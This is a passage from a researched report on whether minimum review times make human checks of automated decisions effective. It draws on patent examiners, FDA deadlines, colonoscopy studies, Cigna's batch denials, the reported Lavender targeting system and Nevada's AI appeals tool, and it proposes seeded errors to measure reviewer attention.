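| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 points | 3.2 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |
| GS-13, with authority to sign some decisions | 25.3 | 16.1 points | 7.7 points |
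| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 points | 10.8 points |

Examiners granted 68 per cent of applications overall, so a rise of 11 to 19 points is large. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner, the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. That estimate uses the larger figures, which are not adjusted for experience. After adjustment, the rises at GS-9 and GS-11 could be due to chance.

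Examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, they found 54.5 per cent of the earlier documents cited in the patents they issued, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share was four points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Obviousness made up 45.4 per cent of the types of rejection they used, and that share fell by 4.4 points. These changes look small beside the rise in grants, but both measures are crude. The obviousness measure, for example, records whether an examiner raised the objection, not how many of the applicant's claims she rejected.

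### Experience, pay and supervision

Among examiners at GS-12 and above, Frakes and Wasserman found that grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while examiners stayed in the same grade. An examiner's grant rate was two percentage points lower in her fifth or sixth year at GS-14 than in her first, and about seven points lower from the ninth year on. If examiners were simply becoming more lenient with experience, grant rates should also have risen between promotions. Obviousness rejections showed the opposite pattern to grant rates. Examiners may learn to build better rejections over the years, until a promotion takes away some of the time they need.

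An earlier study by Lemley and Sampat found that more experienced examiners grant more patents, but it compared different examiners with one another, using applications filed in a single month. Frakes and Wasserman get the same result when they make that kind of comparison. When they follow each examiner over time and account for grade, the grant rate rises in the first few years and then declines. The experienced examiners in the earlier study may have been those who were lenient from the start and stayed in the job.

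Higher pay doesn't explain the jumps well either, because examiners also get raises within a grade, and those raises did not lead to more grants. Supervision is harder to rule out. The last two promotions in the table let an examiner sign off on more of her own work, so she could cut corners more easily. Grants also rose at earlier promotions, which didn't change the formal rules on supervision, but supervisors may still have checked the work less closely.

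Frakes and Wasserman argue that a shirking examiner would have no particular reason to drop obviousness rejections, which fell the most consistently. That isn't very convincing, since someone who wants less work might well drop the most laborious task first. The pattern within grades is better evidence, because supervision could explain it only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then slowly became stricter again.

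### Whether the extra patents were invalid

A higher grant rate doesn't prove that examiners made more mistakes, because junior examiners with plenty of time might have been rejecting good applications. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and they look for signs that the extra patents were poor.

One sign of a patent's quality is whether its owner pays to keep it in force. If an examiner grants more patents and the average renewal rate falls, the added patents must be below average, provided the others are as good as before. Patents issued by examiners at grade GS-14 were about 22 percentage points less likely to be renewed after four years than those issued by examiners at GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight.

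This explanation can't account for all of the eight-year figure, so something else must have lowered renewals too. The study's estimates imply that examiners grant about 54 per cent of applications at GS-7 and 73 per cent at GS-14, so the extra patents make up about a quarter of those issued at GS-14. Even if owners abandoned all of these and renewed all the others, the average renewal rate would fall by only 26 percentage points. Renewal is also a better measure of commercial value than of validity, because an owner may drop a valid patent that earns nothing and keep an invalid one that deters competitors.

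### A second opinion from Europe

*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), a later study of drug patents, uses a better measure of error by comparing US decisions with those of the European Patent Office. Drug companies usually apply for the same patent at both offices. The European office has similar legal standards but gives its examiners more time and has them work in teams, so a US decision to grant a patent is more likely to be wrong if Europe refuses it.

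They separated patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents, which cover features such as a new dosage or a slow-release version. Active ingredients are easier to check because examiners can search for a chemical structure and the rules on obviousness are clearer. GS-11 examiners have almost 25 hours for a drug patent, while GS-14 examiners have fewer than 18.

Secondary patents that examiners issued in the year after a promotion were 9.7 percentage points less likely to have won approval in Europe than those issued the year before (95 per cent confidence interval, about 6 to 14 points). The drop for active-ingredient patents was 2.3 points, which could be due to chance, although the comparison included only 162 such patents. Lawsuits over secondary patents also became more common after promotions, but that estimate is less precise.

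This time Frakes and Wasserman knew the exact date of each promotion. The European approval rate was roughly flat before the promotion, dropped when it happened, stayed low for several quarters and returned to about its old level by the end of the year. Examiners may have needed that long to adjust to the shorter allotment. In a summary of their first study, Frakes and Wasserman had proposed phasing in each cut over a year so that examiners could adapt.

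But examiners might also have taken extra care before a promotion and relaxed for a few months afterwards. Frakes and Wasserman found little relationship between an examiner's European approval rate and how fast she rose through the grades, so extra care would have done little to speed up her promotion. Examiners may not have known this, however.

A reform in February 2010 helps to settle the question because it had nothing to do with promotions. The Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application, about a tenth of the allotment for drug patents. Afterwards, European examiners approved more of the secondary patents that US examiners issued, with no sign that approvals were already rising. Patents on active ingredients showed no such change. Another reform that year could explain the difference, but only if it improved decisions on secondary patents alone. The 2010 reform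 is the most relevant evidence here for a mandatory review period, since the employer added time for everyone and decisions seem to have improved. It supports giving reviewers more time, but it doesn't test a lock that prevents them from deciding early.

The European comparison covers only patents that the US granted, so it can't show whether examiners with more time also refuse more good applications, which would be the equivalent of a wrongful override. In the larger sample of drug applications, 50 per cent more time was associated with a grant rate almost 13 percentage points lower, and some of those additional refusals were probably mistakes.

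### Drug approvals before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new drugs can be sold. Until 1992 it had no time limit. A law passed that year let it collect fees from drug companies and in return set review deadlines of six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. Congress cut the 12-month deadline to 10 months in 1997. The agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars if it missed its deadlines.

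The deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before 1992, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth.

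Researchers still dispute whether the rush made drugs less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to cause serious safety problems. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* that 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) later received a severe "black box" warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others (about 11). Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings and accused the FDA of missing many too. With so few cases, a handful of corrections can change the result a good deal.

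In a 2012 study of 337 drugs, Carpenter and colleagues again found a link between deadlines and safety problems. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of getting a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the FDA gave too little attention to the last stages of a review, when it settles a drug's label and plans how to manage its risks.

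Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis still contained errors and left out obvious explanations. With corrected data and additional controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had a stake in the answer, but their objection is plausible because so few drugs had serious problems.

The design also has a weakness, because drugs do not reach the last weeks before a deadline at random. A drug may get there because its trial results raised difficult questions, and it might have had safety problems however long the FDA took. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the priority status and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition, but they could not allow for a reviewer's private doubts. The patent studies mostly avoid this problem because supervisors hand out applications more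 or less at random.

Officials may also rush when no law requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 18.6 per cent of drug approvals in the US, Europe and three Asian countries came in December, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also surged at month-ends, before Thanksgiving in the US and before Lunar New Year in Asia. In the US and the EU, where the researchers had safety data, drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects. These drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to reach a decision in December.

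Cohen and colleagues think regulators want to finish pending work before a new period begins. *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported the FDA's reply. The agency said that almost 40 per cent of its approvals between the 1980s and 1992 came in December, and that approvals have been more spread out since. The US data begin in 1980 and average 15 per cent in December, so if the FDA is right, the recent share must be below 15 per cent.

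The researchers suggest a "holding tank", in which the agency would review some drugs from busy periods again before final approval. This would give reviewers more time, whereas the holds in US benefit law give time to the person affected.

### From examiners to AI reviewers

Nevada wants to cut its process from three hours to five minutes, or by 97 per cent. We can't predict the effect of such a cut from the patent studies, because examiners lost 10 to 15 per cent of their time at each promotion and still had many hours left. Examiners also search, compare and write themselves, and they do each of these tasks worse with less time. Nevada's referee receives a finished draft, so some of the three hours went on work that the software now does.

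Patent examiners and Nevada's referees both have to search for what someone else left out. An application comes with the applicant's own list of earlier documents, and the examiner has to look for any relevant ones it omits. Nevada's draft presumably cites the evidence for its conclusion, and the referee has to find omitted evidence, such as page 14, herself. This search takes time even when the document is polished, and it is easy to skip. But referees may see less reason to search if they think of the software as neutral, whereas examiners know that the applicant wants a patent.

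The drug patent findings suggest that extra time would help most in reviews where evidence is hard to find. Time mattered less for patents on active ingredients, where examiners had good search tools. Frakes and Wasserman also found that promotions did less harm when the European office had acted first and the US examiner could probably read its search report. Both findings fit the models in which clearer evidence, such as a link to page 14, can replace time.

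Examiners also had a reason to use additional time, because they had to write an argument to reject an application, and their allotted time had been too short to develop one. They resemble careful reviewers who are cut short by a quota more than reviewers who rush and trust the software.

The most useful parallel may be that both jobs have a default decision. An examiner who runs out of time has to grant the patent, so haste pushes her toward granting. For a referee, signing the draft is quicker than revising it and facing an investigation, so a tighter quota should lead her to accept more drafts, including more wrong refusals. Nevada could reduce this effect without a minimum review time by requiring the referee to write her own reasons before she signs a refusal and by dropping the automatic investigation when she overrides one.

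## Minimum inspection times in colonoscopy

Patent examiners had less time for each application after every promotion, but no rule made them keep reviewing an application once they had decided. Doctors who screen for bowel cancer have had a recommended minimum inspection time for more than twenty years. In a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling it back out. Growths can lie flat or sit behind folds, so a hurried or inattentive doctor may miss them.

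The most important growths to find are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopy Unit Level Interventions to Improve Adenoma Detection Rate* (Arora, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 136 doctors in which each additional percentage point in this rate was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of cancer after the examination. Hospitals can record both inspection times and detection rates, so they can check whether a minimum time works.

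### The six-minute correlation

*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (Barclay, Vicari and colleagues, 2006) covers 2,053 screening examinations by 12 experienced doctors at one practice. The doctors' average withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes in examinations where they removed nothing. Those who averaged at least six minutes found growths, mostly adenomas, in 28.3 per cent of patients, compared with 11.8 per cent for the faster doctors.

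A US task force had already recommended six minutes in 2002, and professional societies raised the figure to eight in 2024. The standard is an average over examinations in which the doctor removes nothing, so a doctor can finish an easy one in five minutes and spend nine on a difficult one. A ten-minute lock on every case would not allow doctors to vary their time in this way.

Careful doctors may simply take longer, as careful referees do. Finding a growth also lengthens an examination, because the doctor stops to remove it. Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026) address this second problem in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*. In their 31,780 colonoscopies from Israel, the detection rate was 7.7 per cent in the fastest quarter of examinations and 36.5 per cent in the slowest. They then measured each doctor's pace only in examinations where the doctor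 found nothing and took no tissue. On that measure, the fastest quarter of doctors had a detection rate of 14.6 per cent and the slowest quarter 23.6 per cent. Averaging over each doctor's cases would narrow the gap somewhat anyway, but much of the original difference probably came from the time spent removing growths.

Nevada's records would have the same flaw. A referee who rejects a draft has to revise it, so reviews that end in an override would take longer even if the extra minutes had not helped her find the error.

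Most of the remaining difference was between the fastest quarter of doctors and the next quarter, who had a detection rate of 21.0 per cent. The gains levelled off after about seven minutes. Pace explained only 19 per cent of the variation in doctors' detection rates. Among the 44 doctors who averaged between six and eight minutes, rates ranged from 10.2 to 41.3 per cent.

### What happened when hospitals set a minimum

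Sawhney, Cury and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time*, report on an institution that asked all 42 of its doctors to take at least seven minutes. Over 23,910 colonoscopies, compliance rose from 65 per cent to almost 100 per cent. The number of polyps found per examination, 0.48 at the start, did not increase. (Polyps include harmless growths as well as adenomas.)

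The practice that had produced the six-minute correlation had more success. Barclay, Vicari and Greenlaw (2008), in *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection*, combined an eight-minute minimum with careful inspection techniques. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, reports that the doctors were to spend two minutes on each segment of the bowel, and Arora and colleagues add that the doctors met to discuss an article on technique. Detection rose from 23.5 to 34.7 per cent. Doctors who still averaged less than eight minutes found growths in only 23.3 per cent of patients, compared with 37.8 per cent for the others. That suggests technique alone was not enough, although the faster doctors may have been less thorough from the start.

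Baker, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of 6-minute colonoscopy withdrawal time policy on polyp detection rate*, found no significant change in polyp detection after a community hospital adopted a six-minute minimum in 2008. Doctors found polyps in 20.9 per cent of examinations shorter than six minutes and in 48.3 per cent of longer ones. But the overall rate was about 47 per cent, which implies that only about 3 per cent of examinations were short. Even if the policy had raised detection in all of these to the rate of the longer ones, the overall rate would have risen by about one percentage point. A mandate can therefore have little effect even when longer examinations are strongly correlated with detection. Baker and colleagues nevertheless concluded that six minutes should be mandatory.

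An Irish hospital also required inspections to last at least six minutes, had nurses time its three doctors and displayed the time on the screen. Polyp detection was higher than before.

Other hospitals timed their doctors without imposing a new minimum. *Effect of simply recording colonoscopy withdrawal time on polyp and adenoma detection* (Taber and Romagnuolo, 2010) compared the five months before and after one centre began recording times. *Effect of quality metric monitoring and colonoscopy performance* (Razzak and colleagues, 2016) followed six doctors at a veterans' hospital in Pittsburgh. Their manager told them that nurses would time them but gave them no target. *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate* (Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues, 2016) studied seven doctors at a Swiss hospital, where nurses first timed them secretly with stopwatches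 and then told them about it.

Some of the rates below are for polyps and others for adenomas, so they are comparable only within a row:

| | Known pace | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-minute rule (Sawhney) | 65% of examinations complied at the start | 0.48 polyps per examination | No increase |
| Eight-minute rule with technique (Barclay) | Doctors averaged 3.1 to 16.8 minutes before | 23.5% | 34.7% |
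| Six-minute rule (Baker) | About 97% complied overall | 46.6% | 48.2% |
| Six-minute rule (Irish hospital) | Untimed before | 21% | 33% |
| Timing only (Taber) | 11 minutes once timed | 37.7% | 41.2% |
| Timing only (Razzak) | 9.7 minutes once timed | 46.4% | 42.6% |
| Timing only (Vavricka) | 4.5 minutes before, 7.3 after | 21.4% | 36.0% |

The rises in the Barclay, Irish and Vavricka rows were statistically significant. None of the other changes was.

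Arora and colleagues pooled five before-and-after studies of timing, including the Irish, Pittsburgh and Swiss ones. The odds of finding an adenoma rose by 35 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 7 per cent fall to a 96 per cent rise, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a large one. In the two studies that measured an increase in withdrawal time, the odds rose by 65 per cent, which was statistically significant.

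### Randomised trials

Before-and-after studies can't separate the effect of the extra minutes from that of other changes made at the same time. Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate*, randomly assigned 1,027 patients to a withdrawal of nine or six minutes and used a timer to adjust the doctor's speed. Doctors found adenomas in 36.6 per cent of the nine-minute group and 27.1 per cent of the six-minute group. The difference was larger among less experienced doctors (36.8 against 23.5 per cent). Aziz, Haghbin and colleagues (2023), in *9-Minute Withdrawal Time Improves Adenoma Detection Rate Compared With 6-Minute Withdrawal Time*, combined three trials with 2,159 patients and found that the longer withdrawal raised the detection rate by 23 per cent in relative terms (95 per cent confidence interval, 9 to 40 per cent).

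In another trial, 15 doctors in China examined each of 733 patients twice in a row, once for nine minutes and once for six, in random order. The first examination found adenomas in 42.3 per cent of patients when it lasted nine minutes and 33.5 per cent when it lasted six, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. Judging by what the second examination found, the first missed 14.5 per cent of adenomas when it lasted nine minutes and 36.6 per cent when it lasted six. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the longer examination, because patients who had it first then had only a six-minute second examination, which was more likely to miss the same adenomas again.

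An earlier trial avoided this problem by giving every patient a second examination of six minutes. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the four doctors, though highly skilled, missed 48 per cent of adenomas when the first examination took three minutes and 23 per cent when it took six.

These trials are better evidence for a minimum review time than any of the experiments with AI advice, because they tested skilled people at their own job and the extra time led them to find more of what they were looking for.

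### Why the results differ

The policies have a mixed record partly because some doctors were already slow. The doctors in Pittsburgh averaged 9.7 minutes once timed, and the doctors Taber and Romagnuolo studied averaged 11 minutes in screening examinations that found nothing. If they had worked at a similar pace before, timing could have added little. The Swiss doctors had finished 85 per cent of such examinations in under six minutes, so they had much more room to improve.

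This explanation fits the seven-minute policy less well, because about a third of examinations were shorter than seven minutes at first. But if each of those became two minutes longer, the average would rise by only 0.7 minutes. At the 1.5 percentage points per minute that Khader and colleagues estimate, adenoma detection would rise by about one point. The gain could be larger if the short examinations had been very short. Still, a policy that adds a minute or two to a third of cases may achieve little overall, even when doctors use the time well.

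Doctors may also have used the time poorly. Barclay's protocol divided the eight minutes among the parts of the bowel, and the timer in Zhao's trial adjusted the doctor's speed. A rule that sets only the total time lets a doctor hurry past the difficult folds and linger where there is little to see. No study here directly compared the two kinds of rule, so this explanation is a guess. However, Vavricka, Khader and Arora and their colleagues all think technique may matter at least as much as time.

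Being watched could also explain gains that hospitals attribute to extra time. Vavricka and colleagues call this the Hawthorne effect, after studies in which factory workers became more productive when they knew they were being observed. The Swiss doctors took 2.8 minutes longer, which would raise detection by about four percentage points at Khader's rate and about nine at the rate in Zhao's trial, but detection rose by 14.6 points. Extra attention may explain the rest. However, with only 558 patients, the true increase could have been from about 7 to 22 points, so the extra time alone might explain the whole increase.

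Being observed does not always help, however. Nurses also timed the doctors under the seven-minute policy, and the doctors received reports on their compliance. In Zhao's trial, doctors worked to a timer in both groups, so the timer cannot explain why the longer examinations found more. But the doctors had to know which patients were to get nine minutes, and may have tried harder with them.

What managers measure may matter as well. Arora and colleagues found that report cards for doctors, which usually compared their detection rates with those of their peers, raised the odds of finding an adenoma by 28 per cent. Having a nurse or technician also watch the screen for growths raised them by 25 per cent. Both effects were significant. In Pittsburgh, the manager later told the doctors that detection rates would count too, with a bonus for exceeding 25 per cent. Detection did not change significantly,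 perhaps because all six doctors already exceeded the target. But three of them began to rate fewer patients' bowels as adequately clean, although the preparation had not changed. If an agency scored referees on the errors they catch, they might similarly start to report more files as incomplete.

### What carries over to checking AI outputs

An agency should find out how long its reviewers already take before it sets a minimum. If Nevada's referees spend eight minutes on most drafts, a five-minute rule would affect few cases, as the six-minute policy did in the community hospital. The agency would learn most about the rule by randomly assigning drafts to a longer or shorter minimum, much as the trials did with patients, and comparing how many planted errors referees catch.

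The two-minute segments suggest a better design than a lock on the final button. The software could show the referee the transcript in parts and have her note the relevant evidence in each before moving on. She would then be less likely to spend the whole minimum time on the first three pages and never reach page 14.

The benefit of more time carries over less well, because a doctor withdrawing a camera has little choice but to look at the bowel, while a referee can wait for a lock to expire without reading. Monitoring is also harder, because the nurse in the Swiss hospital stood in the room and could see roughly what the doctor was doing, but a manager can't see what a referee is doing from a software log.

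The doctors in these studies also searched for growths themselves and had no draft answer to accept, so they spent the extra time forming their own judgement. The results therefore apply better to delaying the display of a draft than to a lock that starts after the draft appears.

Growths are also common. In most of these studies, doctors found them in a fifth to a half of patients, so careful inspection turned one up several times a day. Wrong drafts may be much rarer, and a referee who seldom finds one may stop looking long before the minimum time is up. Doctors also learn from the laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma, but a referee who signs a bad refusal may never find out that it was wrong.

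Detection rates also leave out most of the harm from excessive caution. A doctor who removes a harmless polyp exposes the patient to a small risk of bleeding, but this does not lower the adenoma detection rate. Taber and Romagnuolo suspected that the slight increase they saw came mostly from small growths that were not adenomas. If Nevada counted only the bad drafts its referees caught, it would likewise miss any rise in wrongful overrides.

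## Records of how long reviewers of deployed systems take

There is much less public information about how long people take to check AI outputs than about how long doctors spend on a colonoscopy. Most known review times come from leaked records, unnamed staff or official forecasts, and the organisations involved often dispute them.

### Cigna's batch denials

The best-known figure is 1.2 seconds, the average time that doctors at the health insurer Cigna spent on each of the more than 300,000 requests for payment they denied over two months in 2022. ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported it in March 2023 from internal Cigna records. The doctors used a system called PxDx, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it and sends mismatches to a company doctor, who signs the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors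 did not see patients' records, and one described signing 50 denials in ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or more than 170 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna had previously paid many small claims without looking at them, because a full review could cost a few hundred dollars, sometimes more than the bill. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If every denial had needed a full review, Cigna would probably have lost money on them. A long minimum review time might therefore have led it to go back to paying such claims without review, which would have benefited patients.

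The records suggest that employers gain from fast reviews and set the pace. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Patients bore most of the cost of a wrong denial, and Cigna expected only 5 per cent of them to appeal. The volume targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme created similar incentives.

But more time would not have corrected every denial. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor, received a $350 bill for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter cited his records, so someone at Cigna had apparently looked at them and still reached the wrong answer.

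Nobody knows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. In a 2023 letter to Cigna, which ProPublica also reported, a member of Congress pointed out that about 80 per cent of certain denials issued before treatment were overturned. That rate may not apply to PxDx, which deals mostly with small bills for care that patients have already received.

Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in a lawsuit by its customers, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no alternative. It argues that its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

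In March 2025 the judge dismissed the customers' main claim for benefits but let their claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed. He let them proceed because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October for their request to represent other customers, and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. The court had therefore not yet considered how long the doctors actually took.

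### Twenty seconds per target

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who described an AI system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. The officers knew the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

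Checking the target's sex can catch an error only when the system has marked a woman, so it can't reveal that a man has no connection to a militant group. Twenty seconds may well have been enough for the check the officer described, but that check would miss most possible errors. According to Abraham, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or the machine's basis for marking a target. A longer minimum time would have changed little unless the army had also required them to do so.

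The army rejects this account. In its response to the Guardian, the IDF said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. A spokesman said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target (UPI, 2024). Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, noted that the officers were unnamed and that Fortune magazine could not verify their accounts. The rules the army described may have existed without everyone following them, since the officers were describing what happened in practice.

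Lawmakers are still debating whether human approval is enough. At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Nevada's forecast

The five minutes in Nevada's plan covers only the software's work, as The Nevada Independent reported in 2024. In early 2026, a spokesperson for the state's employment department said the human check could add another 10 to 30 minutes, according to the outlet's article *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The whole process would then take 15 to 35 minutes, which is 81 to 92 per cent less than the original three hours, rather than 97 per cent less. Some simple appeals take only ten minutes by hand, and the tool would save no time on those.

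If the department's new forecast is right, a ten-minute minimum review time would affect few reviews in Nevada, because ten minutes is the bottom of the forecast range. A critic in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* argued that the state would save time only if the review were "very cursory". But on the department's figures, a half-hour review would still save most of the three hours spent on an average appeal. It is less clear whether half an hour is enough to check the evidence, because nobody has published how the three hours were divided between reading and writing.

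These were forecasts, since the department had not yet launched the tool. When the department tested it on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director said both faults had been fixed. A referee who read only the draft would not notice a missing document. State senator Skip Daly worries that staff will become comfortable with the tool, and forecasts made before the launch can't show whether they will.

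### What a short time proves

If a review took 1.2 seconds, nobody read the file, but the decision may still have been right. If Cigna's list is right, a doctor who looks at the two codes for ten minutes will not improve the decision. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said it cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny. The customers complain that Cigna promised them a doctor's judgement but only looked up their claims in a list.

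Quick approvals can also be right when the reviewer does exercise judgement. A referee may need only two minutes to confirm that a claimant filed her appeal a year after the deadline.

An average also doesn't show how much review times vary. If half of a referee's reviews take 30 seconds and the other half take 19 and a half minutes, the average is ten minutes. An agency would learn more by comparing review times with the length of the files. If a 200-page transcript takes the referee no longer than a 20-page one, she probably isn't reading either in full, unless she has a reliable way to find the relevant pages.

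### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate is the share of automated outputs that reviewers change. A low one may mean that the tool is good or that the reviewers are idle. A simple formula shows why:

override rate = (share of drafts that are wrong × share of those overturned) + (share of drafts that are right × share of those overturned).

Here are three imaginary offices, each with 1,000 drafts and an override rate of 2 per cent:

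| | Wrong drafts from the tool | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts overturned | Wrong drafts that go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful referees | 25 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Weaker tool, inattentive referees | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Weaker tool, referees who override at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98 |

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for overseeing AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. These are 2 and 2.5 per cent in the office with the good tool, but 2 and 10 per cent in the other two, which should alarm a manager. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is fair over a long period but too strict over a short one, because if 1 per cent of drafts are wrong, a referee has about a 60 per cent chance of receiving no wrong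 draft among her next 50.

An overturn rate that matches the tool's error rate doesn't prove that the reviewers are careful either. If they overturned a random tenth of the weaker tool's drafts, they would match its error rate exactly and still let about 90 of the 100 wrong drafts through.

The comparison also needs a reliable error rate. Nevada's contract with Google requires the AI's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. If the workers read the AI's ruling before deciding for themselves, they may accept some wrong rulings and overstate the tool's accuracy. The department could avoid this by having referees decide a sample of appeals without seeing the AI's draft, then comparing their decisions with the AI's.

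### Seeded errors

An agency can tell the three offices apart by adding known errors to the queue. If these were as hard to spot as the tool's own errors, the careful reviewers would catch about 80 per cent of them, the inattentive ones 20 per cent and the random ones 2 per cent.

Other high-risk fields already test people with planted cases. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, cites both as models for testing the people who oversee AI. It cautions that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in normal work, because people behave differently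 when they suspect a test.

An agency needs a fair number of seeded errors to judge one reviewer. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. That is enough to distinguish her from a colleague who catches two, but not from one who catches 12. The agency also needs to include some drafts it knows are correct, as Ghanem's proposed tests do. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

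The hardest problem is making planted errors realistic. When Rastogi and colleagues planted errors by reversing an AI's correct predictions about students, participants caught most of them at the longest wait but few of the AI's own errors. Ghanem measures this kind of gap with the coincident-failure ratio, which is the share of the machine's own errors that a reviewer misses divided by the share of independently planted errors that she misses. A ratio of 1 means that she misses both kinds at the same rate, and a higher ratio means that the reviewer and the machine tend to fail on the same cases.

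Suppose half of Nevada's files are easy and half are hard. The tool gets 2 per cent of the easy files and 18 per cent of the hard ones wrong, while the referee misses 5 per cent of errors in easy files and 35 per cent in hard ones. On average, the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the referee misses 20 per cent of errors seeded evenly across the files. From these averages, the agency would expect 10 per cent of 20 per cent, or 20 in every 1,000 drafts, to go out with errors. The true number is 32, because most of the tool's errors are in the files where the referee is weakest. The coincident-failure ratio is 32/20, or 1.6.

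Drafts from old appeals in which Nevada's tool cited the wrong law or missed a document may be better test material than reversed decisions, because they contain errors the software really made. The department could put those drafts back into the queue, as long as it kept them from reaching a claimant.

### When reviewers see the bias and follow it

Reviewers can spot some bad recommendations quickly. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they would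 repay a loan. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the participants decided without AI recommendations. Another third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so a participant could quickly see that a woman had lost points for her gender.

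Participants were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and participants sometimes overrode it to suit their own preferences. Before the task, German and Italian participants had tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

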